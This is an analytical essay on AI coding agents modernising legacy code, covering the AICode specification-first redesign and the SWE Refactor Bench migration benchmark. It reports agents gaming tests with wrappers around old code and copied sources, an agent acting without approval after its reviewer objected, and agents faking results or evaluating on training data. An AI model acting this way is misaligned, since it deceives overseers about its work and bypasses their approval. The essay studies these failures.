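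The first attempt might have been acceptable if the client had wanted only a port. Changing the structure made the work harder and removed the line-for-line match between old and new code. Mistral doesn't say that the person who helped the agents knew the simulator, and a good programmer may have been enough. The simulator's original authors were gone, but the client still had engineers who understood reservoirs, and they chose which intermediate values had to match.

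Peterson's own project, a rewrite of KEGGanim, had a similar advantage. KEGGanim is a 2008 web tool that animates gene activity on diagrams. The University of Tartu still runs it, so its results could be recorded and used to test the new version written with Claude Code. If an organisation can no longer run its old program, it loses this way to test a rewrite, and an agent's reading of the code becomes much harder to check.

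### Knowledge outside the repository

Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* says old systems hold institutional knowledge that "now exists only in the code itself". It calls understanding the code the most expensive step and offers Claude Code as a way to automate much of the exploration. If all the surviving knowledge were in the code, a careful enough agent could recover it.

Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, assumes instead that an old system's repository (its code and related files) is "no longer a complete description" of how the system behaves. Some of that knowledge is in the older services the system relies on, staff members' memories, and other teams' expectations.

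Anthropic is right that a programmer's reasons may survive only in their effects on the code. But a contract stays in force after the programmer who implemented it has left, and it may not be recorded in the code, as with the library's care homes.

Suppose the water company wants its new program to charge everyone to the exact cent, which would mean dropping the old rounding rule. The old code shows how the rule works and that it applies to tariff 7, but not why it was added, because the same eight lines could have been written for different reasons. The company may have promised the rule to a landlords' association in a contract, it may date from when tariff 7 customers paid in cash, or a programmer may have misunderstood a request.

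The company has other places to look:

| Question | Where to look | What the company might find |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule still affect anyone? | Logs from the live system | It ran for 1,200 customers last month |
| How much money is involved? | Past bills | An average of 6 cents a bill, or $864 a year |
| When did it appear? | Version history and old change requests | March 2004, a week after tariff 7 began |
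| Does another system rely on it? | Records of file transfers, and staff in accounts | A payments program rejects totals that aren't multiples of 5 cents |
| Does a contract require it? | The contract archive, the legal department and customers | An agreement from 2004 with a clause on rounding |

An agent with access to the logs, bills and version history could answer the first three questions by itself. It could also search the contracts, using the date from the version history to decide where to start. It may need people to answer the other questions, but they don't have to understand the billing program. A lawyer who couldn't explain what the program should do can still check whether an agreement mentions rounding. Rule extraction therefore helps even when it can't supply the reason for a rule, because the team can then ask other people specific questions instead of looking for an expert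 on the system.

Failing to find a contract doesn't prove there isn't one. Keeping the rule would cost the company $864 a year and add a few lines of code, whereas removing it might overcharge 1,200 customers in breach of an agreement, so it is sensible to keep it. A port can keep every unexplained rule for the same reason, but a redesign that keeps 300 of them may produce much the same system as before.

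Live data can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to ask about. Google Cloud's Dual Run tool runs the same work on an old mainframe and its replacement at the same time, then compares results such as daily reports and transactions. For the water company, a month of this would test the usual bills thoroughly but miss a discount that applies only in December. The company would also have to stop the new system from sending customers duplicate bills, and it would still need to decide which of the old system's behaviours to keep.

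Vendors leave that choice to the client. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* advises companies to define a target, a certificate and a promotion policy. For the water company, these would presumably be a description of the new system, the evidence it must produce to count as correct, and the conditions for putting it into use. The guide says agents can finish the work in months, but managing the change within the organisation still limits how fast the project can go. OpenAI's *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025) likewise has engineers focus on architecture and business rules while the agent translates the code.

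Both companies would gain from promising that agents could do everything, so their decision not to suggests that agents can't. But they may also prefer the client to be responsible if something goes wrong.

A team can write much of the certificate without an expert. The certificate might require that the new program reproduce the last three years of bills to the cent. The target is harder to write, because somebody has to know what the company wants to change. The promotion policy needs someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk, such as the chance that the contract about rounding exists after all.

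Osmani would make these decisions separately for each part of the system. He divides old code into three zones, and wants a person rather than an agent to draw the map:

- In green zones, which have good tests and few connections to the rest, agents can work freely.
- In yellow zones, where quality is mixed, somebody must first write characterization tests, which record what the code does now, whether or not it is right.
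- In red zones, such as billing, payroll and permissions, a person works with the agent on every step, or the work doesn't happen.

He also asks for a short memo before work starts in a yellow or red zone. To write it, an agent explores the code without changing it and lists who owns it, what calls it, what tests exist and which questions remain open, with a source for each claim. Without the memo, the next agent has to repeat the research.

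These precautions are harder to apply when nobody knows the system. Osmani's red zones include code that only a few people understand, and at the water company nobody understands any of the billing code. An engineer working with the agent there can check whether its citations support its claims and whether the bills match, but can't tell from memory that a rule is missing. The company could make up for some of this by writing characterization tests from its past bills before the agent changes anything. It would still need to assign someone to investigate tariff 7, with enough time to search the contracts and call the customers.

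## AICode: an agent-written specification and no human code review

A program can also become too large for a programmer who still works on it to understand. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) describes a redesign of part of AICode, a coding agent that runs inside the editor VS Code. Abenhaïm is AICode's only developer and built it with AICode's own help. When the redesign began, AICode had 717,725 lines of TypeScript in 3,648 files. The agent wrote the specification and the code. Abenhaïm skimmed the specification and didn't review the code.

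### A panel that had to stay open

AICode shows each session with the agent in a panel. A background process sends the user's request to a language model and passes the reply to the panel a piece at a time. The code relied on the invariant that a panel stays open for as long as its request is running. If the user closed the panel, AICode killed the request.

This caused trouble because panels sometimes ran out of memory and turned grey. The user then had to wait without seeing anything, or kill the request and start again. Abenhaïm wanted to close the grey panel while the request kept running. A list at the side of the screen would show the request, with a button to stop it, and clicking the entry would reopen the panel as if it had never been closed. The rest of the reply would then arrive with nothing missing or repeated.

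The change was much smaller than the port of Bun, but it was a redesign. The background process had always had an open panel to send text to. Now AICode had to store the text while the panel was closed and deliver it later. Abenhaïm thought such a change would normally require rewriting the affected parts from scratch. The old program couldn't supply the expected results, because its sessions had never continued after their panels closed.

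### Specifications before code

Abenhaïm's method is a version of spec-driven development, in which people or agents write down what a program should do before an agent writes the code. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, point out that software engineers have recommended writing the specification first for five decades. The practice was hard to sustain because specifications were slow to write, went out of date and were difficult to match to the code. An agent can draft one in minutes and work from ordinary prose. The researchers found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, almost all of them added since the start of 2025.

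There is still little evidence that the practice helps, and most of it comes from companies that sell tools for it. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, who reported that agents behaved more reliably but that planning and review took more effort. These practitioners used specifications mainly for new features.

One attraction of a specification is that a person may be able to check it when the code is too long to read. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, described a coding agent in 926 words and had Claude Code build it. The new agent then correctly built another one from the same description. Monperrus concludes that the specification is the thing to keep, because an agent can regenerate the code at any time. Anyone can read 926 words in a few minutes, but the agent's specification for AICode's panels ran to 55 pages.

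Agents often fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions, so it matters who writes the specification. According to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), they also have trouble recognising that information is missing, even when asking for it would improve the result. A person writing the specification might notice the gaps, but if an agent writes it, the agent's assumptions become part of the document that everyone later treats as correct.

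### Thirty-one audits

Abenhaïm's prompt was about 20 lines long by his count. The work then went through five phases, using OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol as the model:

1. The agent studied the request and the existing code, and agreed the scope with Abenhaïm.
2. It wrote a specification covering changes to 110 files.
3. In each refinement round, a fresh session compared the specification with the existing code and corrected the specification.
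4. The agent wrote the code.
5. In each verification round, a fresh session compared the new code with the specification, which Abenhaïm had frozen by then, and corrected the code.

Refinement took 14 rounds of about 35 minutes each. The agent made roughly 85 corrections, although Abenhaïm had to estimate the number for five of the rounds. It also kept finding parts of the program it had overlooked, so the list of affected files grew from 110 to 160. Round 13 produced eight corrections and round 14 produced none, and Abenhaïm then froze the specification.

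The agent at first declined to write any code. It explained that a partial change would leave the program in an inconsistent state, and proposed ten steps. Abenhaïm asked for three instead, and the agent finished them in under two and a half hours. Fixing the compilation errors and failing tests took another session of less than an hour.

The 17 verification rounds then produced 116 corrections, in this order:

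- 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0, 0.

Abenhaïm's rule was to stop after two consecutive rounds without a finding. No one ran the program until then. It did what he had asked for, and he saw no bugs then or in about thirty later working sessions. In total, the agent made 201 corrections and changed 189 files, 31 of them new. The redesign took three days and used $2,430 worth of model time.

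Abenhaïm skipped the code review because he thought nobody could follow a change with so many connected parts. The change added 23,663 lines. At 400 lines an hour, a careful reader would need about 59 of the 72 hours in the three days for those lines alone.

Only the new behaviour lacked a test oracle, though he describes the task as having none. AICode already had a large set of unit tests, and they showed no regression after the change. In the notation of Barr and colleagues, those tests supplied D, the verdicts on everything the change should have left unchanged. Nobody had ΔD, the verdicts on closing and reopening a panel. The agent wrote new tests for its code, but it based them on its own idea of what the code should do.

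### One case, chosen by the toolmaker

Abenhaïm, whose company distributes AICode, chose this redesign from about 4,000 commits because it was hard. He also directed the work and judged the result. A hard case is better evidence than an easy one, but one success doesn't show how often the method works. Even if it failed on one hard job in three, most single reports of it would describe a success.

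Abenhaïm also ran no control, such as the same job with a different agent or without the audits. Since nobody ran the program between the coding and the end of verification, we can't tell whether it already worked after three rounds, or how many of the 116 corrections fixed something a user would have noticed. Saving a copy after each round and testing the copies later would have shown this fairly easily.

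AICode's source code is private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment or judge the quality of the result. But Abenhaïm has published the specification and more than 1,500 pages of session logs, mostly in French. Anyone can also download the versions before and after the change and try closing a panel. He suggests that an independent operator apply the same method to a public codebase, which would be much stronger evidence.

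### A choice the agent made alone

On the Hugging Face page for *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, a reader asked where the agent had been forced to pick a direction and how Abenhaïm knew it had picked the right one. Abenhaïm gave the reopening of a panel as an example. AICode sets up the panel, replays the text that arrived while it was closed, and receives new text from the model, all at nearly the same time. His prompt didn't specify an order.

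Suppose the full reply is "The library opens at nine on Mondays". AICode has stored "The library opens" by the time the user reopens the panel. The words "at nine" arrive during the replay, and "on Mondays" arrives after it. The result depends on the order:

- If the panel shows new text immediately, "at nine" may appear before "The library opens".
- If the panel ignores new text until the replay is over, "at nine" is missing.
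- If "at nine" goes into both the stored text and the live stream, it may appear twice.
- If the panel queues new text during the replay and then shows only what the replay didn't include, the sentence comes out right.

The last arrangement is the obvious choice here, but a real panel must also handle a user who closes it halfway through, or a model that finishes during the replay. The agent chose an order and wrote it into the specification. Abenhaïm told the reader, "How do I know it picked the right one? I don't." He said the task was far too complicated for him and compared himself to a technical lead who looks over a team's work, runs it and probably approves it, though a technical lead can normally ask someone on the team who understands the change.

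Once the order was in the frozen specification, the verification rounds could no longer reveal a mistake in it. Agents checked the code against the specification, so they would approve code that followed a bad choice and "correct" code that departed from it for a better one. The refinement rounds were more likely to expose a mistake, but they compared the specification with code that had never needed to reopen a panel in the middle of a standard session.

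Using the program can reveal such a mistake, because anyone can see that a sentence is scrambled. But these faults may appear only when text arrives at the wrong moment. A fault that appears in one session in 20 has about a 21% chance of not appearing in thirty sessions, and one that appears in one session in 100 has about a 74% chance. Abenhaïm says he also stress-tested the program, so he may have reopened panels far more than thirty times.

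Agents' specifications often leave things out as well. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 real bug reports to fix, sometimes with a formal specification, meaning one precise enough for a computer to check code against. With a correct specification, the share of bugs it fixed rose from 85% to 95%. When it had to write its own, it did no better than with none. Only 56% of its specifications passed the researchers' audit, and the most common fault was covering only part of the required behaviour. AICode's prose specification went through 14 rounds of correction, so it may have been more complete, but those rounds relied on the same model to find what was missing.

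### What two clean rounds can show

Abenhaïm argues that the method doesn't need the model to be reliable in any single round. Suppose a round has a 0.2 chance of finding a particular defect, and the rounds are independent. The chance that the defect survives all 17 is

- 0.8¹⁷ ≈ 0.023, or about 2%.

If the code started with 30 such defects, fewer than one would remain on average, so repeated audits can be very useful even if each one misses four out of five defects.

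Suppose there are also five defects that the model can't detect, perhaps because they follow from a mistake in the specification. All five survive 17 rounds and would survive any number more. They also don't affect the stopping rule, because the last two rounds come back clean whether or not these defects exist.

The rule isn't very strict even for defects the model can detect. If each remaining defect has a 20% chance of being found in each audit, two audits in a row will miss all of ten defects only about 1% of the time, but they will miss a single defect 64% of the time. Any one mistake the agent introduced while making its ten corrections in round 15 would also have a 64% chance of being missed, because only two audits followed.

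The counts from AICode don't fit this simple model. If all 116 defects had been there from the start, each with a 0.2 chance of being found in any round, the first round should have found about 23 and the fifteenth about one, but both found ten. The corrections may have introduced new defects, some defects may have been much harder to find than others, or the sessions may have looked at different parts of the code. In any of these cases, 2% is too optimistic for some of the defects.

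The specification also seems to have been incomplete when refinement stopped. It listed 160 files, and round 14 hadn't found anything missing, but the finished change touched 189. Abenhaïm explains that the agent added the extra files during coding and verification, though some may have needed only trivial edits.

### Other tests of repeated audits

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how much repeated readings help an AI auditor find faults. The auditor read short Python functions that passed the tests it could see but might fail hidden ones. One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty functions, and eight readings together caught 30.0%. If every faulty function had had the same 10.7% chance of being caught each time, eight readings would have caught about 60%. Evidently the auditor kept finding the same easy faults and missing the harder ones.

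Three kinds of AI auditor all missed 57 of the 110 faulty functions, even after repeated readings. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of those cases, the written specification didn't settle what the function should do. These would be the invisible defects in the calculation above. Across the eight readings, the auditors also flagged 16% of the correct functions, so some of AICode's 116 corrections may have changed correct code.

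The wording of the audit instructions also affects what the auditor finds. When Dong added a sentence telling it to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, the number of faulty functions it flagged in a single reading rose from 10 to 25, out of 56. It may have flagged more correct functions as well, but the sample was too small to be sure. So two clean rounds may only mean that the auditor has nothing more to report under one set of instructions.

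In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) used a similar stopping rule when auditing 7,152 lines of instructions for a group of AI agents. Nine rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. The single defect in round 8 was probably the most serious. One agent wrote a value under the name `priority_score`, and the next expected it under `fix_priority`. Calboreanu stopped after one clean round but recommends two, the rule Abenhaïm used for his code.

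In a side experiment, Calboreanu planted five defects in a small example and gave it to models from four companies, three times each. Grok 4.3 missed the same defect in all three runs, while the other models caught it every time. An auditor who used only Grok could have repeated the check many times without finding it.

One remedy is to have a different model review the work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review files containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the files found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. Two reviews by that other model did about as well, so the gain may come from its ability rather than from combining two models. Song also found no significant benefit from reviewing in a fresh session instead of the one that produced the work, though some of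 the records behind that comparison are uncertain.

AICode used fresh sessions of the same model throughout. Bun's adversarial reviewers were also separate sessions, but they could compare the new code with the old Zig code. Abenhaïm argues that an audit gets its independence from the frozen document, regardless of who carries it out. That is reasonable for code that departs from the document, provided the model recognises the difference. *Articulate but Wrong* (Purnachandra Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026) tested this on short programs that 11 models had converted from Python 2 to Python 3. When a model had changed what a program did, it approved its own version in 31.7% of cases. One model correctly explained that the two versions of Python divide whole numbers differently, then concluded that the result would be the same. However, some models caught every such change in their own work, and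 most of the 11 are now old.

The most realistic test comes from *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026). Agents wrote new versions of ten Linux tools from their manuals, and other agents audited them in fresh sessions until the auditors had no more objections. The new version of `make`, a tool programmers use to build software, passed all its agent-written tests and went through more than 20 rounds of audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages with it, and repairing it took about another week.

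The audits in that study caught many smaller defects, and they sometimes corrected each other. In `grep`, which searches text, one audit wrongly flagged a setting that the manual allows, an agent changed it, and the change was reversed after the next audit. When Shafique and colleagues fed random input to the finished tools, they found 5 distinct failures in the agents' versions and 19 in the standard ones. So the audited code was robust, but it didn't necessarily do everything it was supposed to do. Abenhaïm's thirty sessions of ordinary use are therefore better evidence that his panels work than the two clean rounds are.

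### What the person supplied

Abenhaïm chose the goal. He knew how annoying a grey panel was and decided that fixing it was worth redesigning code that worked most of the time. He also made the decisions that users would notice, such as showing the stop button only while the panel is closed and the request is still running.

He gave the agent more technical help than he suggests. He wrote on Hugging Face that the prompt contained no hints about the codebase or the timing problems. But in the prompt, which his paper reproduces, he directed the agent to EasyAgents, another part of AICode that already streamed active sessions, separated old messages from new ones and guarded against losing text. He told the agent to study that code, warned that it was full of pitfalls, and asked for a reusable version before anything else. As with SkyWalking's compilers, the program already contained code the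 agent could build on, and here an expert had pointed it out.

The agent also worked under about 250,000 characters of standing instructions, enough to fill a short book. They contain hundreds of rules added after its earlier failures. Someone else with the same model and the same 20 lines wouldn't have had these instructions, so the $2,430 doesn't include everything the result depended on.

During the work, Abenhaïm mostly started the next round and decided when to stop. Abdo and Brom (2026), who consider his study the closest to their own, took a larger part in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*. They had to approve every document before their agents could start the next stage. An AI reviewer found serious faults in the first version of every specification. It also reviewed revised versions of documents in which it had previously found no serious faults, and in 6 of those 30 repeat reviews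 it found some. The revisions may have introduced these faults, or the earlier reviews may have missed them.

Human approval didn't always work as intended. In one project, the agent asked whether to keep or replace the figures in a book chapter, and took an unclear reply as permission to replace them. The AI reviewer objected that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes without asking. The researchers noticed the change because they knew what the chapter was supposed to look like, and later had to order the agent to restore the old figures.

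Abenhaïm's judgement of the finished program was similar. He couldn't say whether the agent had chosen the best order of steps for reopening a panel, but he could close one mid-reply, reopen it and see whether all the text was there. After the release, he changed his mind about one detail of the interface, and the agent had to edit only one source file and its tests. He takes this as a sign of a clean design, though one small change is weak evidence.

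## SWE Refactor Bench: twenty migrations with no human help

Abenhaïm left most of the technical decisions to an agent, but he still started each round, decided when to stop and tried out the result. In *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) had coding agents move 20 open-source projects to a different language, framework, platform or set of build tools, and nobody answered the agents' questions or corrected their mistakes. Of 520 attempts, 28 produced a complete migration in which the testers found no difference from the original.

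That is a far worse record than one would expect from the ports of Bun and the Copilot runtime. The researchers, who work at Einsia.AI and Tsinghua University, defined success in a way that partly explains the difference.

### The tasks

A program's stack is the technology it relies on. Each task replaced one part of the stack:

| What changed | Tasks | Example | Lines of code | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
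| Language | 7 | cmark, which formats text, from C to Rust | 4,400 to 39,800 | 12 to 30 hours |
| Framework | 7 | ChartMuseum, a package server, from Gin to chi | 800 to 94,800 | 6 to 16 hours |
| Platform | 3 | SQLite, a database, from ordinary operating systems to WebAssembly | 16,000 to 358,000 | 6 to 10 hours |
| Build tools | 3 | Gson, a Java library, from Maven to Gradle | 19,000 to 78,800 | 6 hours |

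A framework gives an application its overall structure and does work, such as interpreting web requests, that may not appear in the application's own code. Build tools compile the source code and package the result for users. WebAssembly is a restricted environment that lacks some services an operating system normally provides, so SQLite had to run without them.

The agent worked in a container with no network access except to its model. It had the original code, the tools for both stacks, and written requirements that specified the target stack and its version. It could build and run the original any number of times, which gave it as good a reference for correct behavior as any port can have. But it never saw the tests used to score it.

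Hong and colleagues tested eight models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 26 configurations. Each configuration tried every task once.

### Passing every test without migrating

A submission had to meet two conditions:

- The new stack builds the program, and the old stack is gone from both the code and the build.
- The program's observable behaviour, such as its printed output, its web responses and the files it installs, is exactly the same as before.

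Tests can check only the second condition. Suppose the town library asks an agent to rewrite its Python loans program in Rust, and the agent writes ten lines of Rust that start the old program, pass it the dates and print its answer. The fine for a book returned ten days late is still $2.00. Every test passes, and adding more tests wouldn't help, because the program that supplied the expected answers is still doing the calculation. The library has gained nothing, since it still has to maintain the Python.

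A migration starts with every test passing, so an agent that returns the original code unchanged will pass any set of tests recorded from that code, however large. Most coding benchmarks avoid this problem by starting from a bug, so at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it.

Hong and colleagues call this "blindness". They describe shortcuts such as copying the C code into a file with a new extension, writing a thin Rust layer that calls the original C, and rewriting some functions while others still depend on the old ones.

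### Three stages of checking

The researchers therefore began with a migration audit. A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the old and new code and answered five to ten questions about the project, such as whether the build still compiled any C. It answered each question three times, and the majority answer counted. A migration that failed any question scored zero.

The behavioural tests came next. Hong and colleagues had recorded how the original programs responded to 130,118 checks, an average of about 6,500 per task. A single wrong response also resulted in a score of zero.

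In the last stage, agentic verification, six other agents received both versions of the program and each had an hour to find a difference. Five had an assigned area to search, such as the program's web addresses, and the sixth could search anywhere. A difference counted only if the agent submitted a test that passed on the original and failed on the new version, and the result had to repeat three times.

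A submission that passed the audit and every fixed check scored

- 0.4 + 0.6 × (verifiers that found nothing ÷ 6).

If four of the six verifiers found nothing, the score was 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.8, or 80 out of 100. Hong and colleagues accepted a migration only if all six found nothing. They don't regard acceptance as proof that the two versions are equivalent, and they award points per verifier because each failed search adds a little evidence that they are.

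### Where the attempts failed

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did not migrate and failed at least one fixed check | 150 |
| Did not migrate but passed every fixed check | 30 |
| Migrated but failed at least one fixed check | 252 |
| Migrated and passed every fixed check, but a verifier found a difference | 60 |
| Accepted | 28 |

Altogether, 340 attempts passed the migration audit, and 88 of those also passed every fixed check. Only 7 of the 20 tasks produced an accepted migration.

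The table also shows that only about a quarter of the 118 attempts that passed every fixed check were complete migrations with no known difference. Of the rest, 30 had failed the audit and 60 had differences that another agent found within an hour.

The most common failure was a finished migration with mistakes in it, often only a few. Of the 340 attempts that passed the audit, 58% got at least 99% of the fixed checks right, but only 26% got them all right. Recovering a program's main behaviour seems to be the easier part. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, reports that AI can reimplement entire programs without access to their source code.

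An agent can do nearly everything correctly and still score zero. If it had a 99.9% chance of getting each check right, and the checks were independent, it would pass all 6,500 about once in 670 attempts. At 99.99%, it would pass them all about half the time. In practice failures cluster, because one faulty function can fail dozens of checks, so the actual odds are better than these rough estimates.

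Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 47.0 out of 100, with 5 of its 20 migrations accepted at its second-highest effort setting. It attempted each task only once per setting, and at the other four settings it scored between 20.5 and 34.5, including 31.0 at the highest effort, so luck probably accounts for some of the 47.0. Its average over all five settings was about 32. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with a best score of 28.5.

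The results also varied by type of migration:

| What changed | Attempts | Migrated | Also passed every fixed check | Accepted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 | 31.4 |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 | 17.2 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 | 12.0 |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 | 5.6 |

An agent that replaces the build tools can leave most of the program's own code alone, but one that rewrites the program in another language has to replace all of it. Even the count of four accepted language rewrites overstates how well the agents did, because three of them moved a program from JavaScript to TypeScript, which is largely JavaScript with added type information. The fourth moved go-yaml, a library of about 12,000 lines, from Go to Zig. Nine of the 14 accepted framework migrations came from the smallest project in the benchmark, an 803-line server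 for uploading files.

### A missing /#/

Eighteen attempts failed exactly one fixed check. Four different models did so on the same project, passing 21,768 of 21,769 checks when they moved a small blogging site called Conduit from Vue to React, two frameworks for building web pages.

The old site used hash routing, which puts the name of the current page after a # in the address. A browser doesn't send that part to the server. It loads the site's home page, and the site's JavaScript then reads the part after the # and displays the right article. When somebody visited the old site's plain address, ending in /, the JavaScript changed the ending to /#/, but the React version left it as /.

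Hong and colleagues write that this breaks every bookmark and shared link to the site, which would be true if the new version ignored everything after the #. But the same submissions passed all the other checks. If those checks included visits to pages such as /#/login, as they probably did, the old links still worked and only the address shown on the home page changed. Four models probably made the same mistake because React's routing tools normally don't change the address.

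Five models also made the same mistake as each other with PyCryptodome, a Python encryption library. They moved it to new build tools and passed 380 of 381 checks, but the finished package had a blank description, so its page on the public Python package index would have been empty. A person who looked at the page would have noticed immediately, and the agent could presumably have fixed it in minutes.

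### A header cut in a different place

The differences that only the verifier agents found were more obscure. ChartMuseum stores packages of settings for running software on groups of servers. A user can upload a package through a web form or send the file by itself. ChartMuseum handles these two kinds of request with separate functions, and it chooses between them by reading the request's Content-Type header, which describes what the request contains.

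For a form, the header gives the type of content, then a semicolon, then a boundary, the piece of text that separates the form's fields. Gin, the old framework, kept whatever came before the first space or semicolon. The agent's replacement kept whatever came before the first semicolon. The results are the same unless a space comes first:

| Header | What the old version kept | What the new version kept |
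|---|---|---|
| `multipart/form-data; boundary=x` | `multipart/form-data` | `multipart/form-data` |
| `multipart/form-data ; boundary=x` | `multipart/form-data` | `multipart/form-data` and a space |

With the extra space, the new version no longer recognised the request as a form. It sent the whole request, including the boundaries, to the function that expects a bare file, so the upload would presumably fail or store an unusable package.

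This rule isn't in ChartMuseum's own code, because Gin applied it. The benchmark's designers didn't know about it when they wrote their tests, and an expert on ChartMuseum might not have known either, so missing knowledge of the system didn't cause this failure. Gin's code was presumably in the container, since the old version had to compile there, and an agent could have found the rule by reading that code.

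The verifiers found similar differences elsewhere. SQLite deletes two temporary files when a user switches a database out of a certain mode, but the WebAssembly version deleted only one. The original go-yaml accepts a time with a decimal comma, such as 21:59:43,10, but the Zig version treated it as ordinary text.

Hong and colleagues consider any such difference decisive because some user may depend on the old behaviour. This is Hyrum's law again, and it's a reasonable rule for a library with thousands of unknown users. But hardly any program sends a space before that semicolon, so a maintainer who learned of the difference might well release the new version anyway.

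The number of migrations accepted also depended on which models ran the verifiers. The two verifiers running on Claude Opus 5 found differences in 55.7% and 53.4% of the submissions, while the other four, running on weaker models, found them in 22% to 26%. Without the two Opus verifiers, Hong and colleagues would have accepted 46 migrations instead of 28. Some of the 28 therefore probably contain differences that a stronger model would find.

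When a verifier found a difference, it typically took 17 minutes. A team carrying out a real migration could give each failing test back to the agent that wrote the code. Hong and colleagues used the verifiers only for scoring, so their results don't show how many of the 60 rejected migrations an agent could have repaired.

### How the model judge compared with people

A language model's audit of a migration could be unreliable, and one wrong answer could reduce a good submission's score to zero. The judge answered each question three times, and all three answers matched 96.3% of the time. But 35 of the 340 passing attempts had at least one question on which the vote was two to one.

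Hong and colleagues compared the model judge with people by asking two software engineering researchers who hadn't worked on the benchmark to assess 156 attempts from six tasks. The researchers used the same questions as the model and didn't see its verdicts. They agreed with it on 140 attempts, or 90%. The model was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements.

These errors hardly affected the final results. Of the 14 attempts that the model rejected but a person would have passed, 12 failed the fixed checks anyway. The two that it passed but a person would have rejected both failed at a later stage. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under test, but it didn't favour GPT models. It passed 57% of their submissions and 73% of the rest.

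Each researcher assessed three of the tasks, so each attempt had only one human verdict, and we can't tell how often two researchers would have agreed. The researchers also worked from the same questions as the model. Their agreement with the model is good evidence that it applied the questions correctly, but little evidence that the questions were the right ones.

### Line-by-line translations of cmark

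The judge's rejection of five cmark attempts is debatable. All five translated the program from C to Rust, passed all 4,184 fixed checks and met seven of the eight audit criteria, including that no C source remained and that the build compiled no C. They failed only the criterion of whether Rust was really the implementation. The new code followed the C statement by statement and, like the C, managed memory by hand, in passages marked as unsafe.

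Hong and colleagues argue that people move from C to Rust for memory safety, and that these translations didn't provide it. The person who assessed the cmark attempts must also have rejected at least four of the five. But by the benchmark's definition, all five had migrated, because the new stack built the program and the old one was gone. The audit made the task partly a redesign by also requiring a change in how the program handles memory.

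The cmark results give some support to Sumner's choice of a close translation for Bun. The judge accepted six other attempts as real reimplementations of cmark in Rust, but all six failed at least one fixed check. Only the close translations preserved all the tested behaviour. An agent might do better by producing a close translation first and then improving it in small steps, using the tests to catch mistakes.

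Bun's port differed somewhat from the rejected versions of cmark, however. Agents had worked out memory lifetimes before translating, and by July only about 3.5% of the Rust was in unsafe blocks, so it might have passed a similar audit. Accepting the five cmark translations at this stage would also have raised the average for language rewrites from 5.6 to only 8.3, even if all five had then passed every verifier.

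### Why ports in production did better

The Rust version of Bun is in wide use. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in the Claude Code program on his computer. But Bun's port would almost certainly have failed this benchmark. It had at least 19 regressions, and six agents with an hour each to compare the two versions would very likely have found at least one.

It might even have scored zero. Only the Rust version could read the deeply nested configuration file, so if the fixed checks had included that file and expected the old error, this one improvement would have cancelled the rest of the score.

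Claude Opus 5 scored much higher on a benchmark with a more tolerant standard. In *XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents had to move 20 machine-learning projects from PyTorch to JAX, two frameworks for building and training AI models, and from graphics processors to TPUs, Google's AI chips. They also had to set up the new machine themselves. To pass, the new version had to reproduce one of the project's results within a tolerance, and the finished model's weights had to load into the original program. Claude Opus 5 passed 15, compared with 5 of 20 at its best setting in SWE Refactor Bench. The tasks are too different to attribute the whole gap to the standard, but matching one number approximately is clearly easier than matching thousands of responses exactly.

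XStack also shows why a looser standard still needs an audit. Cai and colleagues had AI judges review the 102 results that reached the target, and the judges rejected 56. One agent had included the published figure in its results beside its own. Another had tested its model on the model's training data.

Bun's agents also had the advantage of seeing and running the tests, so every failure helped them work out what to fix. An agent in SWE Refactor Bench never learned which hidden check it had failed. In an ordinary project, somebody would have told the agent about the missing /#/ or the blank package description.

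Sumner also gave the agents guidance that they would otherwise have had to work out themselves. His 600-line porting guide, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, barred several popular Rust libraries and Rust's standard functions for files and networking, because Bun handles those operations itself. Without this rule, an agent might have used the standard functions and changed Bun's behaviour in many small ways.

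XStack measured, on a small scale, how much it helps to tell an agent which experiment counts. Opus 5 passed 12 projects without that information. After each failure, the agent received one message describing the right experiment and could change only the script that ran it. It then passed three more projects.

Some of this correction doesn't need a person. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *T2J-BENCH*, gave agents 63 migrations from PyTorch to JAX without a change of hardware, and removed PyTorch from the scoring machine so that a wrapper around the old code would earn nothing. Scores ran from 0 to 1 according to how closely the new version's calculations and training matched the original's. Claude Code with Opus 5 scored 0.649. The researchers then organised its work into a loop:

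1. The agent identifies where the new version still differs from the original.
2. It changes the code to remove those differences.
3. It runs both versions on matching inputs and records which properties hold, which fail and which remain unclear.
4. It uses that record to choose the next changes.

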